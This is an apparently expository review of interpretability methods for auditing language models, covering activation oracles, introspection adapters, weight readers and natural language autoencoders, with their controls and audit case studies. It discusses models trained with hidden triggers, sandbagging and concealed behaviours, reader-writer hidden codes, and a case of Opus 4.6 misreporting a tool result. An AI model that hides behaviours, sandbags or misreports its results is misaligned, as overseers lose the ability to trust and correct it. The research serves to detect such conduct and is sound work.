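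The autoencoder probably lost points because of how its descriptions are written. They usually open with a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mention the topic only in passing. The agent treated the genre as the important finding because it appeared in nearly every description, while the topic appeared in only some. An oracle can avoid this problem because the auditor chooses the question. The comparison used only three models and five runs for each, so the ranking of the methods could easily change on another set of models.

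### Adapters that make a model describe itself

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, do without injection. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own fine-tuning. Unlike an activation oracle's adapter, this one runs on top of the fine-tuning, so training covers the combination:

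L = −Σ log p(y | q, with weights W + Δᵢ + S)

W is the original model, Δᵢ is the change from the i-th fine-tuning, q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and y is the right answer. The sum runs over many fine-tuned models. Training changes only S, the shared self-description adapter, so S has to work with all of these models.

The researchers made the fine-tuned models themselves, so they knew the answers. In one set of 4,760, each model answers normally unless a trigger makes it bring up a hidden topic. One model brings up the NBA if the user's message starts with "Your SEP code is 432", followed by more digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100 without giving it the triggers.

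A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The adapter for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for asking it twenty everyday questions and guessing the topic from the replies. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although its training included no triggers of that kind.

In a second set, each model had learned from 100 made-up news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. It did well on this too, but neither adapter could do the other's task:

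| Adapter for Qwen3-4B | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The adapter had evidently learned to report one kind of fact, and an auditor who didn't know what kind of change to expect could only have picked the right adapter by luck. It also couldn't find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the three-digit code, it got 0 of 100 right on each of the five models they tried. They suggest a model can recognize a code without storing it in a form it can state, much as a program can check a password against a scrambled version without storing the password itself.

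Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach in *Introspection Adapters*. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, including hidden triggers, odd habits, harmful roles and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). Most of their main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B. After ordinary training, they added direct preference optimization, which teaches the adapter to prefer accurate reports to false ones. They consider the larger model their most important change.

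The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to them. With every tool, an agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, a generous allowance, and succeeded if any of them was right. The success rate was 59% with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that uses a model's internals, a group that includes activation oracles.

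The adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but refuse them in plain English. A program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, which gave a success rate of 57.8%. The answers described the models' failure to refuse but never mentioned a cipher.

False alarms are a serious problem. The adapter reported sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about two sandbagging models that ten earlier methods had failed to catch reliably, but also in 15.8% of its answers about misaligned models that don't sandbag. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. Its reports therefore give investigators something to test, but are weak evidence by themselves.

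Very small adapters can also produce some of the improvement. On Qwen3-14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the information is already accessible inside the fine-tuned model, and that training mainly brings it out. It is less clear whether the adapter works from the changed weights or from the activations they produce. Goel and colleagues also leave this question open for their own method.

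### Reading the weights

*LoRAcles* describes readers that take the fine-tuning update itself as input. According to the model card for *LoRAcle*, a version for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the program compresses the change in weights into a series of vectors called direction tokens and injects them into the reader's residual stream. The reader then answers questions about them. This works without running the fine-tuned model, which could help in finding hidden triggers, since activations reflect only the prompts an auditor tries, while the weights are the same for every prompt.

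A method that would take less compute is to apply the logit lens to the weights, by finding the words that the main directions of an update promote. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three adapters trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one combination of layer and direction, so finding a word in first place didn't distinguish one adapter from another.

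LoRAcles trains many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains a reader to answer questions about the documents from the adapters alone. The documents provide the answers, so nobody has to design hidden behaviours. Performance improved smoothly as the number of adapters grew to 100,000. LoRAcles reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench and calls its readers the first tool with more than trivial success at describing triggers based on meaning. The readers can also describe some behaviours learned through fine-tuning that changed all the weights.

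The size of the vectors matters here, as it does when injecting activations. According to the model card *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, an early version scored 0% on AuditBench because its direction tokens varied 32-fold in size between adapters of different rank. Standard LoRA multiplies the update by α/r, which for a fixed α is 32 times larger at rank 1 than at rank 32. Changing the factor to α/√r brought the sizes closer together, and the best score rose to 48.2%.

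That figure isn't comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters. It comes from a smaller model at its best point in training, with no investigating agent, and a success means that at least one of six generated answers was right. According to the card, loose wording of the correct answers can also inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, which is larger than the gap between the two results.

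AuditBench may also suit this kind of reader well. All 56 of its models are LoRA fine-tunes, as *svd on weight differences for model auditing* notes, so each hidden behaviour comes in a compact update, whereas a company's full training process changes every weight for many purposes at once. The LoRAcles team says its readers are prone to hallucination and find only the most obvious changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tuning.

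### Readers from another model family

Every method so far assumes that the reader and target come from the same base model. When they don't, a trained component has to convert the target's activation vectors into a form the reader can use. The two models' vectors may differ in length, as with Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 numbers) and phi-2 (2,560).

Costarelli and colleagues' phi-2 reader learned to answer some simple questions about Llama. A converter like the one in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* could in principle let one reader read several models, with a small component trained for each, but every new model family needs its own training data and a check that the converter works.

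In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues compared models explaining themselves with models explaining each other. They trained explainers on three kinds of question: what an internal feature represents, how the output would change after an edit to an activation, and how it would change without part of the input. On all three, a model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when those models were more capable. On the feature questions, explainers also did better the more similar they were to the model they were explaining.

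*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the general idea that a model can access facts about its own computation that others couldn't reliably work out from its behaviour. It also cites a study by Song and colleagues as evidence against the hypothesis. Models in the study were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models.

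*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports another negative result. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt were different. Each model was trained once on data about itself and once on data about the other. A model that could look inside itself should learn more from data about its own behaviour than another model learns from the same data. But the other model did just as well, whether the data was about Qwen or Llama.

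The two sets of results disagree partly because they concern different kinds of question. A question about a feature concerns a particular vector, and a copy of the target already has layers that process such vectors, which gives it an advantage even if it has no insight into itself. A question about behaviour can often be answered by learning from examples, which are equally useful to a different model. This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Li, Guo and colleagues also found an advantage when the question was about removing part of the input. Their results on features are more relevant to models that read activations.

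### For and against a copy

The main argument for using a copy is therefore practical. After the same amount of training, a copy will probably read activations more accurately, and the Taboo results show that it can also read them from lightly fine-tuned versions of the target.

The argument against using a copy of the target as the reader is that it may have the same weaknesses. If the target lacks the knowledge to recognize a subtle error in a proof, a copy probably does too, and may be unable to describe what the activation contains. The greater safety worry is that if the target has learned to hide something, a copy might have the same tendency to hide it, because it starts from the same weights.

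How serious this is depends on where the tendency came from. If it came from fine-tuning and the original model is available, the auditor can attach the reader to the original, so that the reader's weights carry no effects of the suspicious training. Those effects remain if the reader is attached to the fine-tuned model, as in stanleytheli's instructions. They also remain in a model with an introspection adapter, although the AuditBench results show that an adapter can often overcome training not to confess.

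If the tendency was already in the original model, no clean copy exists. Shenoy and colleagues studied this problem using two AuditBench behaviours. When they added each behaviour to a model after training the adapter, the adapter drew out the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. When they trained new adapters on models that already had the behaviours, the rates fell to 8% and 10%, still above the 0% seen without an adapter. An adapter trained on a model with a hidden behaviour may learn to treat that behaviour as normal.

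That experiment concerns models describing themselves, and an activation oracle could behave differently. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows that oracles can have similar blind spots. Neither result shows a reader deliberately protecting its target.

A useful test would attach one oracle to the original Gemma and another to a Taboo model, train both on the same data, and have them read the same Taboo activations. If the second oracle found the secret less often, that would mean the target's training had carried over into the reader. For a model under real suspicion, an auditor could also use a reader from another model family alongside the copy. It would probably be less accurate, but it is less likely to make the same mistakes, so disagreements between the two would be worth investigating.

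## Testing whether the answer comes from the activation

A reader can give a correct answer about an activation without using anything the target computed. It may recover the words near the activation and answer from those, which researchers call text inversion. It may rely on facts in its own weights, or pick up a hint from the question. Or its answer may be so general that it fits almost any text. High accuracy doesn't rule out any of these, so researchers need controls:

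| Source of the answer | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby text | The text is about algebra, and the reader answers that the target is unsure about algebra | Give an ordinary model the transcript without the activations |
| The reader's own knowledge | The text mentions Japan, and the reader names the yen | Swap in activations from a target that doesn't know the fact |
| The question | Asked what the target is hiding, the reader answers that it is hiding something | Reword the question, or ask it about a target with no secret |
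| Vagueness | The reader answers that the target is working through a problem | Check whether the same answer fits other activations |

In the strictest control, different target models process identical text, and the same reader receives their activations with the same prompt. Only the activations differ, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from them.

### Recovering the text

Most of an activation oracle's training examples involve predicting the tokens near an activation, so oracles are heavily trained to recover text from activations (text inversion). A transcript-only baseline measures how well they could answer from the text alone.

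Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline on six kinds of factual question that earlier work had used to compare readers, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader for Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly on average from the target's activations. The same Llama model also answered 64% correctly when given the original text and no activations. Ministral-8B answered 68% correctly using only the text and 61% using activations.

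These questions therefore can't show that a reader finds anything beyond the text. Pan and colleagues' reader outperforms probes and patching, but this only shows that it is better at extracting answers that an ordinary model could give without activations.

The baseline doesn't show how the reader arrives at its answers, because activations might not preserve enough of the text to rebuild it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its layer-15 activations. They gave the rebuilt text and the question to ordinary Llama, which never received the activations. It again averaged about 64%, even though the rebuilt texts were imperfect. Texts rebuilt from only one activation instead of the whole sequence were less accurate.

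So text inversion could explain the reader's score, but that isn't proven. The target may already have retrieved "dollar" by layer 15 after reading "United States", and the reader might be decoding that word from the activation. Distinguishing these explanations requires questions that can't be answered from the text.

### Safety-relevant tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three such tests of the released Qwen3 oracles:

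- The target receives an arithmetic problem, and the oracle has to predict the answer before the target writes any of it. The oracle gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- The target has changed its answer to match the user's preference, and its chain of thought defends the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this from a chain of thought with no such influence.
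- A logic puzzle is missing a key piece of information. The oracle couldn't identify what the target was confused about.

The oracles scored at or near chance on all three, but this may not be entirely because they failed to read the activations. If the target works out a sum only as it writes the answer, the earlier activations don't contain the full result. They probably contain part of it, since Chalnev's probe could recover the first digit from activations of Qwen3-8B. The result on user preferences may also depend partly on the threshold for a "Yes", as it did in the AObench test of sycophancy.

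The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to backtrack. But a follow-up experiment with edited reasoning suggested that their correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the activation. A reader could easily have mistaken those answers for insight into why the model was about to backtrack.

The oracles could also detect a weak steering vector in the target before it visibly affected the target's text, which text inversion can't explain. The researchers conclude that the released oracles aren't yet suitable as general-purpose safety tools, but that their limitations look fixable. They recommend that every future evaluation include tasks that control for text inversion and a run with no activations.

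### The reader's own knowledge

The run without activations tests whether the oracle is answering from its own knowledge. The researchers used oracles to look for censored information in Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive topics, but the oracles answered mostly from what they had learned in pretraining. An oracle starts as a copy of its target, so both have learned the same facts, and a correct answer doesn't show which model supplied them.

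The same problem affects models that read activations without special training. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites a 2026 finding by Gong and colleagues that familiar word associations can override the injected activation while a model is describing it.

Removing the activations is a simple control, but it gives the reader an input unlike anything in its training. Swapping in activations from another target avoids this problem. For example, if a reader names the same censored event when it receives activations from a conversation about gardening, its answer came from its own weights or from the question.

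### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues made the PersonaQA dataset to separate the target's knowledge from the reader's. They invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target on made-up biographies and interviews about these people. The reader never trained on this material. The target's test prompts don't state the attributes, so text inversion can recover a person's name but not the answer.

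In the first version of the dataset, the attributes fit the names. A person with a Brazilian-sounding name was usually Brazilian, so a reader could guess the country from the name alone. The LatentQA reader identified the country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary model that received only the text. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, the reader's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and it scored no higher than 8% on any attribute. When they made up both the names and the attributes, every method scored zero.

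The reader's answers about the shuffled version matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. This is good evidence that the reader was inferring attributes from the names.

Li and colleagues then trained the reader on the made-up facts too, using more people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. It now averaged about 24%, close to a linear probe's 25%. They also gave this reader activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the facts. It averaged about 27%, although its score should have dropped if its answers had come from the target's knowledge. Guessing among ten known answers would account for roughly 10 points of either score. The reader could have gotten the rest by recovering the name from the activations and using what its own weights stored about that person.

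Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with activation oracles. The original dataset wasn't public, so they made their own shuffled version with 100 people and 500 generated biographies and interviews for each. The target is given only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle has to answer questions like "What is this person's favorite food?" from the activations. The oracle was trained on the original model, so its training included neither the facts nor a model that had learned them.

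On the open models, the oracles averaged about 14%, against about 5% for an untrained reader. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the broader training data made no clear difference for Claude. Many attributes have values that only three to five of the 100 people share, so always giving the same answer would often score 3% to 5%. The open models' gain over that baseline is modest, but the answer is in neither the text nor the oracle's weights, so some of the gain must come from the activations.

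The score a perfect reader could reach here is unknown. There are too few examples of each attribute to train a probe for comparison, and the 25% from Li and colleagues' probe comes from different data. The targets also answer more than 80% of open questions correctly when asked in text, but do little better than chance when the same facts appear in yes-or-no questions. The activations for a name may therefore hold much less than the target can produce when asked directly.

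The two papers are more compatible than they may seem. Karvonen and colleagues summarize the earlier finding as minor, statistically insignificant improvements over chance, but Li and colleagues compared each method with a text-only baseline. On the shuffled data, the LatentQA reader was not significantly better than that baseline. Untrained patching was significantly better for favorite sport and board game, which Li and colleagues attribute to chance because those attributes have few plausible values and patching gets a separate attempt for every injection layer. The later experiment also used different targets, a new copy of the dataset and readers with much broader training. It shows that some oracles can read facts from activations even when their own weights don't contain those facts, but it doesn't make the earlier reader's answers any more trustworthy.

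### Hints in the question

The question "What is the secret word in this text?" reveals that there is a secret and that it is a single word. A reader could sometimes answer correctly without using the activation, by giving a common word from guessing games. Asking the same question about an ordinary model, or about models with other secrets, would show how often the reader gives that word anyway.

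Reversing a yes-or-no question is an easy test. If a reader outputs "Yes" to both "Is the target confident?" and "Is the target unsure?", its answers come from the wording rather than the activation. Small changes in wording can also affect the answer when the meaning stays the same, as they did for the oracles built from autoencoder readers.

Multiple-choice questions help the oracle even more, because the options supply details it would otherwise have to find. The Qwen3 oracles showed some signal when choosing among several plausible reasons for backtracking, but the fair comparison is with a model that receives the same options and the nearby text but no activations.

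Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem because their prompt is always the same. Their descriptions can still contain habits from the warm start.

### Answers that are too vague to be wrong

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Vague answers are a problem for grading because a lenient grader will accept a statement like "The model is considering its next step", which is true of nearly every reasoning transcript.

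*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a way to measure this. Let μ(c) be the fraction of activations for which a claim c is true. The claim's informativeness is

I(c) = −log μ(c)

With logarithms to base 2, a claim true of every activation, such as "The model is processing text", scores 0. A claim true of half of them scores 1, and one true of one in 1,000 scores about 10. μ(c) has to be estimated, for example by checking an answer against a few hundred other transcripts. If a grader would mark the same answer correct for most of them, the reader should get little credit for it.

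### Identical text, different targets

In September 2026, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues applied the strictest control to Taboo models in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took the four open models for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released autoencoders, and used three versions of each, fine-tuned to hide the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The autoencoders had been trained only on the original models.

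Four prompts are demands for the secret that contain none of the three words. The text before the target's reply is identical for all three versions. At positions in this shared text, the descriptions named the target's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the model, and one of the other secret words at most 2.8% of the time.

Text inversion can't explain this, because the reader would recover the same text in all three cases. The reader's knowledge and prompt can't explain it either, because its weights and instructions don't change. A word like "moon" is also specific enough to be proved wrong. Torrielli and colleagues' result is therefore much stronger evidence that the answer comes from the activation than a high score on film reviews would be.

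But this result covers only one kind of information, a single word that the targets were intensively trained on. The score counts only whether the description includes that word, so the rest of the description could still be false. A reader may well find a hidden word but fail to explain a line of reasoning, so the result also doesn't refute the tests on safety-relevant tasks, which used activation oracles to look for things like the target's confusion about a puzzle.

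### What activations add to a transcript

An auditor usually has the transcript as well as the activations, so the activations can improve the auditor's conclusions only about claims the transcript doesn't settle. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* states this formally. A transcript settles a claim if the claim is true in every run of the model that would produce that transcript. Adding an activation rules out some of those runs, which may settle more claims but can't help with those already settled.

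(This is about what an ideal observer could work out. A weak auditor could still benefit from a description that makes something in the transcript easier to notice.)

How a model would respond to a different prompt is one of the things a transcript leaves open. *Would this change your answer?* tests whether activation tools help to predict it. A language model acting as the predictor receives a transcript and a claim about what would happen if the prompt were changed, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor gets nothing else. The others can also make up to five calls to a tool:

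- With an activation oracle, the predictor chooses part of the transcript and asks a question.
- With a natural language autoencoder, it gets descriptions for up to 32 token positions per call.
- With a sparse autoencoder, it gets a list of active features.

The test is based on the idea that a good explanation of a model's behavior should help someone predict what the model would do in another situation. The predictors can't alter the target's activations or run the target on the changed prompt.

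None of the tools did better than the transcript alone. This is discouraging because claims about why a model acted usually imply something about what it would otherwise have done. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may lack the information, but the tools may also fail to extract it, or the predictor may query the wrong positions. The researchers also point out that doing well on this test would have no direct use, since anyone with access to the target model could run the changed prompt.

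Torrielli and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and Greenblatt (2026), who searched autoencoder descriptions for reasoning that a target model does on math problems without writing it down. The open autoencoders may sometimes reveal such reasoning, but not reliably. Hu and Greenblatt read only the final position before the answer, so they could have missed steps that the target model carried out at earlier positions.

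### False details in autoencoder descriptions

Researchers can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents, such as one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims from each description and judged whether they were true. The judge was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

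A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training even though reconstruction improved. Claims about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", were true more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean royal records, although the text never referred to it. Bazzani and Mossing later reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy.

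Some of the difference in accuracy between themes and details is expected, because a theme applies to far more texts than a quotation does. Even a reader with only a rough idea of the subject would get more themes right. Following the advice to trust themes therefore reduces errors partly because themes contain less information.

The researchers also produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final description appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, which makes sense if invented details vary from one description to the next. But a mistaken association could also recur, because the ten descriptions aren't independent. Their activations come from neighboring positions, and the same reader interprets all of them.

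Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried using the writer to check claims. They deleted one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting a related one worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the differences were too noisy to verify individual claims.

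Deleting related false claims makes the rebuilt activation less accurate, which suggests how these errors survive training. A mention of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history and scholarly in style, which helps rebuild the activation. A vaguer but true claim might help less.

Comparing the descriptions with sparse autoencoder features gave more favorable results, as the active features generally supported the descriptions' claims. However, features tend to represent broad concepts. A feature for Korean history, for example, would fit a description that named the wrong chronicle as well as one that named the right one, so this is mostly evidence that the descriptions get the themes right.

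### Checking for hidden codes

The reader and writer train together, so they could in principle develop a private code, in which an odd phrase or the order of the paragraphs carries information that a person couldn't get from the text. The penalty that keeps the reader's language close to its starting point makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

To test for a code based on particular English words or the order of the points, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French, then measured how much FVE fell. Each change caused only a small drop, which didn't grow over training. These changes would have disrupted such a code.

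Two other changes did lower FVE substantially. One was summarizing the description in two or three sentences, which loses information. The other was making the description more coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. Contradictory claims can't both be true, so this result also suggests that the writer uses false statements.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a similar test on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, with another Qwen model rewriting the descriptions. The effect of each rewrite is given as a fraction of the effect of switching to a description of a different conversation:

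| Change to the description | Effect on the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Rewrite with the same meaning (median) | 2.1% |
| Same words in random order | 15.2% |
| Description of another conversation | 100% |

The rewrites did much less damage than the draft's author had expected. But about 5% of them had more than a quarter of the effect of using the wrong description, and their wording doesn't reveal which ones. The rewriting model and the autoencoder also share their pretraining, so they may share conventions.

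Passing these tests is good evidence that the wording doesn't contain a code, but the tests can't detect a code in the choice of claims. If the reader regularly mentioned a certain Korean king for a type of activation that had nothing to do with him, the mention would remain after the text was paraphrased or translated. The writer could still decode it, while a person would see only a false claim.

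### Identifying an activation and ruling out a close alternative

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a single-author draft from October 2026, also tests Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully, using the same Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder.

The test uses the autoencoder's writer as a judge. It turns a candidate description c into a vector and compares this with the real activation h:

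score(c) = cos(writer(c), h)

where cos is the cosine similarity. For each of 40 conversations, the original description competes with descriptions of eight other conversations. It had the higher score in all 320 comparisons.

The harder comparison is with rivals that differ from the original description in one claim. In one conversation, the user asks about trademark compliance, and the rival only replaces "trademark" with "copyright". The original won 60.2% of the time against these rivals, with a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Results were similar when the rivals had two or four false claims.

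The altered descriptions identified the right activation among the 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals. A description can therefore contain a false claim and still identify its activation about as well as the original does.

The geometry explains why. The reconstruction from the original description typically misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. For small angles these movements combine roughly like the sides of a right triangle, so the new error is

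√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

This agrees with the average increase in error of 0.06 degrees that the draft reports for rivals with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much, so the writer responded more to new wording than to a false claim.

By the same numbers, training gives little reward for getting the claim right. The squared error, 2 − 2 cos θ for vectors of length 1, is 0.1456 at 22 degrees, and falsely writing "copyright" instead of "trademark" raises it to about 0.1464. Describing another conversation adds about 24 degrees and raises the error to 0.61. By this estimate, describing the wrong conversation increases the error nearly 600 times as much as the false claim does.

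Reinforcement learning is unlikely to detect such a small difference. The reader's sampled descriptions differ in many ways at once, and their wording would usually affect the loss more than one wrong noun would. The loss depends only on how well the writer rebuilds one activation, without comparing the description with a close alternative, so a false claim raises the loss only if it makes that reconstruction worse.

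The 60.2% figure measures how well reconstruction distinguishes true claims from false ones, so it doesn't imply that 40% of an autoencoder's claims are false. It agrees with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that the writer is a weak check on individual claims. Reconstruction may still be slightly sensitive to whether a claim is true, because when a program replaced words without deliberately making the claim false, the original gave the better reconstruction only 48% to 51% of the time, slightly less often than when the replacement was deliberately false.

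The evidence is still thin because the result comes from one released autoencoder and one random seed, and only 35 conversations had usable rivals with one false claim. The test also assumes that the original description is true. Autoencoders make many false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false statements, which would pull the score towards 50%. On the other hand, the writer could compare each candidate with the real activation, an advantage no human auditor has. The draft doesn't include a transcript-only baseline, which would probably do very well, since the conversation shows whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright.

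The draft suggests adding close rivals to training and rewarding the reader for descriptions that favor the true account. This requires knowing which account is true. A language model with the transcript can decide that for claims about the text, but the transcript may not contain the answer for claims about what the target is planning.

### Claims about the target's own processing

Auditors can check a claim like "the text is about Korean history" by reading the text, but they care more about claims they can't check this way, such as "the target has noticed that the question is a trick". Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can check the answer independently.

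Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their analysis of false claims covers only claims about the input text. The error rate may differ for claims about processing. A plan might be easier to read than a name from the third paragraph, because the target uses it to produce the next few words. Or descriptions of plans might be less accurate, because the warm start had no transcript of plans to correct the reader's guesses.

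Researchers can get around the problem by fine-tuning a target to hold a known secret, as in the Taboo models, but such a secret may be easier to read than a plan that arises naturally. They can also change the activation and observe the target's behavior. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment that sets a good standard for this, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis of the model's features suggested that it first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably wouldn't have changed this way.

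Even a successful edit can fit more than one description of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the effect of changing "reward" to "penalty" as evidence about what Opus 4.6 believed would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could equally contain a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since the edit would shift the answers in the same direction in each case. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need a situation in which each implies different behavior. Designing such a situation takes work for every claim, and an autoencoder can produce thousands of claims from a single transcript.

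## Use in audits of language models

An audit often starts with a transcript in which the model did something odd and unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find natural language autoencoders (NLAs) useful at this point because they can describe activations without being given a question. The researchers run an NLA over part of the transcript, look for themes that recur across tokens, and give little weight to details that appear only once. They use these themes to form a hypothesis, then check it with another method, such as changing the prompt or searching the training data.

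The check is necessary because readers' outputs often contain false claims. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing report published with the model), Anthropic treats a concept as solidly supported if it appears consistently in the reader's output, especially at several positions. This standard seems too lenient without other evidence, since the same reader interprets every position and could make the same mistake at each.

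### Which tokens to read

Transcripts in real audits often exceed 10,000 tokens, which is roughly the limit for reading every position, so auditors have to choose.

Anthropic screened Mythos Preview's training transcripts with a sparse autoencoder, which takes far less compute than a reader network. A program recorded how strongly features for concepts such as deception activated on each transcript, and flagged the transcript if its highest value was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and researchers reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. They used the reader network only on selected tokens of individual transcripts.

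Torrielli and colleagues studied how to choose positions, using 4.7 million descriptions from the four released autoencoders. A language model judged whether each description was about a known threat, such as an instruction that an attacker had slipped into the prompt. On three of the four datasets, only 1% to 30% of positions produced a description about the threat, so an auditor who picked positions at random would waste most of their effort.

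One study compared thirteen signals from the target model's computation, such as how improbable each token was, with a ranker that uses only the layout of the conversation, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the template before the reply. The ranker beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. On three datasets, reading 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate from reading all of them. For a 10,000-token transcript, that would mean 500 descriptions.

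But each dataset had the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and the ranker learned from labelled examples where to look. An auditor who doesn't yet know what the problem is has no such labels. The success rate also counts any description about the threat, even if it is inaccurate. Auditors can cover more text by averaging neighboring activations, as Bazzani and Mossing do, but this may lose information found at only one token.

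### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room, and Opus replied in Russian.

The reader's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, an obvious cue. The description at the word "next" referred to Russian, and the one at "sitting" called the message broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still replied in Russian.

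The sparse autoencoder feature is useful supporting evidence because the reader was a fine-tuned copy of an early Opus 4.6. If Opus had learned in training to infer that some English-speaking users were really Russian, the reader might have inferred the same thing from the text. A single feature has little capacity to make such an inference.

Anthropic then ran the reader on every token of five transcripts, in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. The language of the eventual reply came up well before Opus used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. (A comparison with similar messages that Opus answered in English would show how well these mentions predict a switch.)

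These early, persistent mentions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty fine-tuning data. If someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, Opus would have learned to look for subtle signs of a user's native language and reply in it. The researchers later found training examples that matched this description.

This is a strong check because the faulty examples exist whether or not the reader is reliable. To prove that these examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would have to train a model without them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, nevertheless calls them the cause.

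### A misreported tool result

In the second case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported the result as 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its system prompt said the user couldn't see the tool's output, but also told it to report results accurately.

Opus might have been trying to deceive the user, or it might have repeated an answer it had already worked out. The reader's descriptions supported the second explanation. They suggested that Opus had calculated 491 before it called the tool, and they mentioned deception only at the token with the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Opus registered the discrepancy as it answered but hadn't planned to deceive.

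They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much particular sparse autoencoder features contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both features influenced the answer, but the first influenced it more.

The February system card gives a different order of events, in which sparse autoencoder features related to bugs and deception first raised the suspicion of deceit and the attribution graph then provided the more innocent explanation. Anthropic used the reader as further evidence on the tokens after "491". The case therefore shows that the reader's output was consistent with other methods, but it is weaker evidence that a reader alone would have led an auditor to the explanation.

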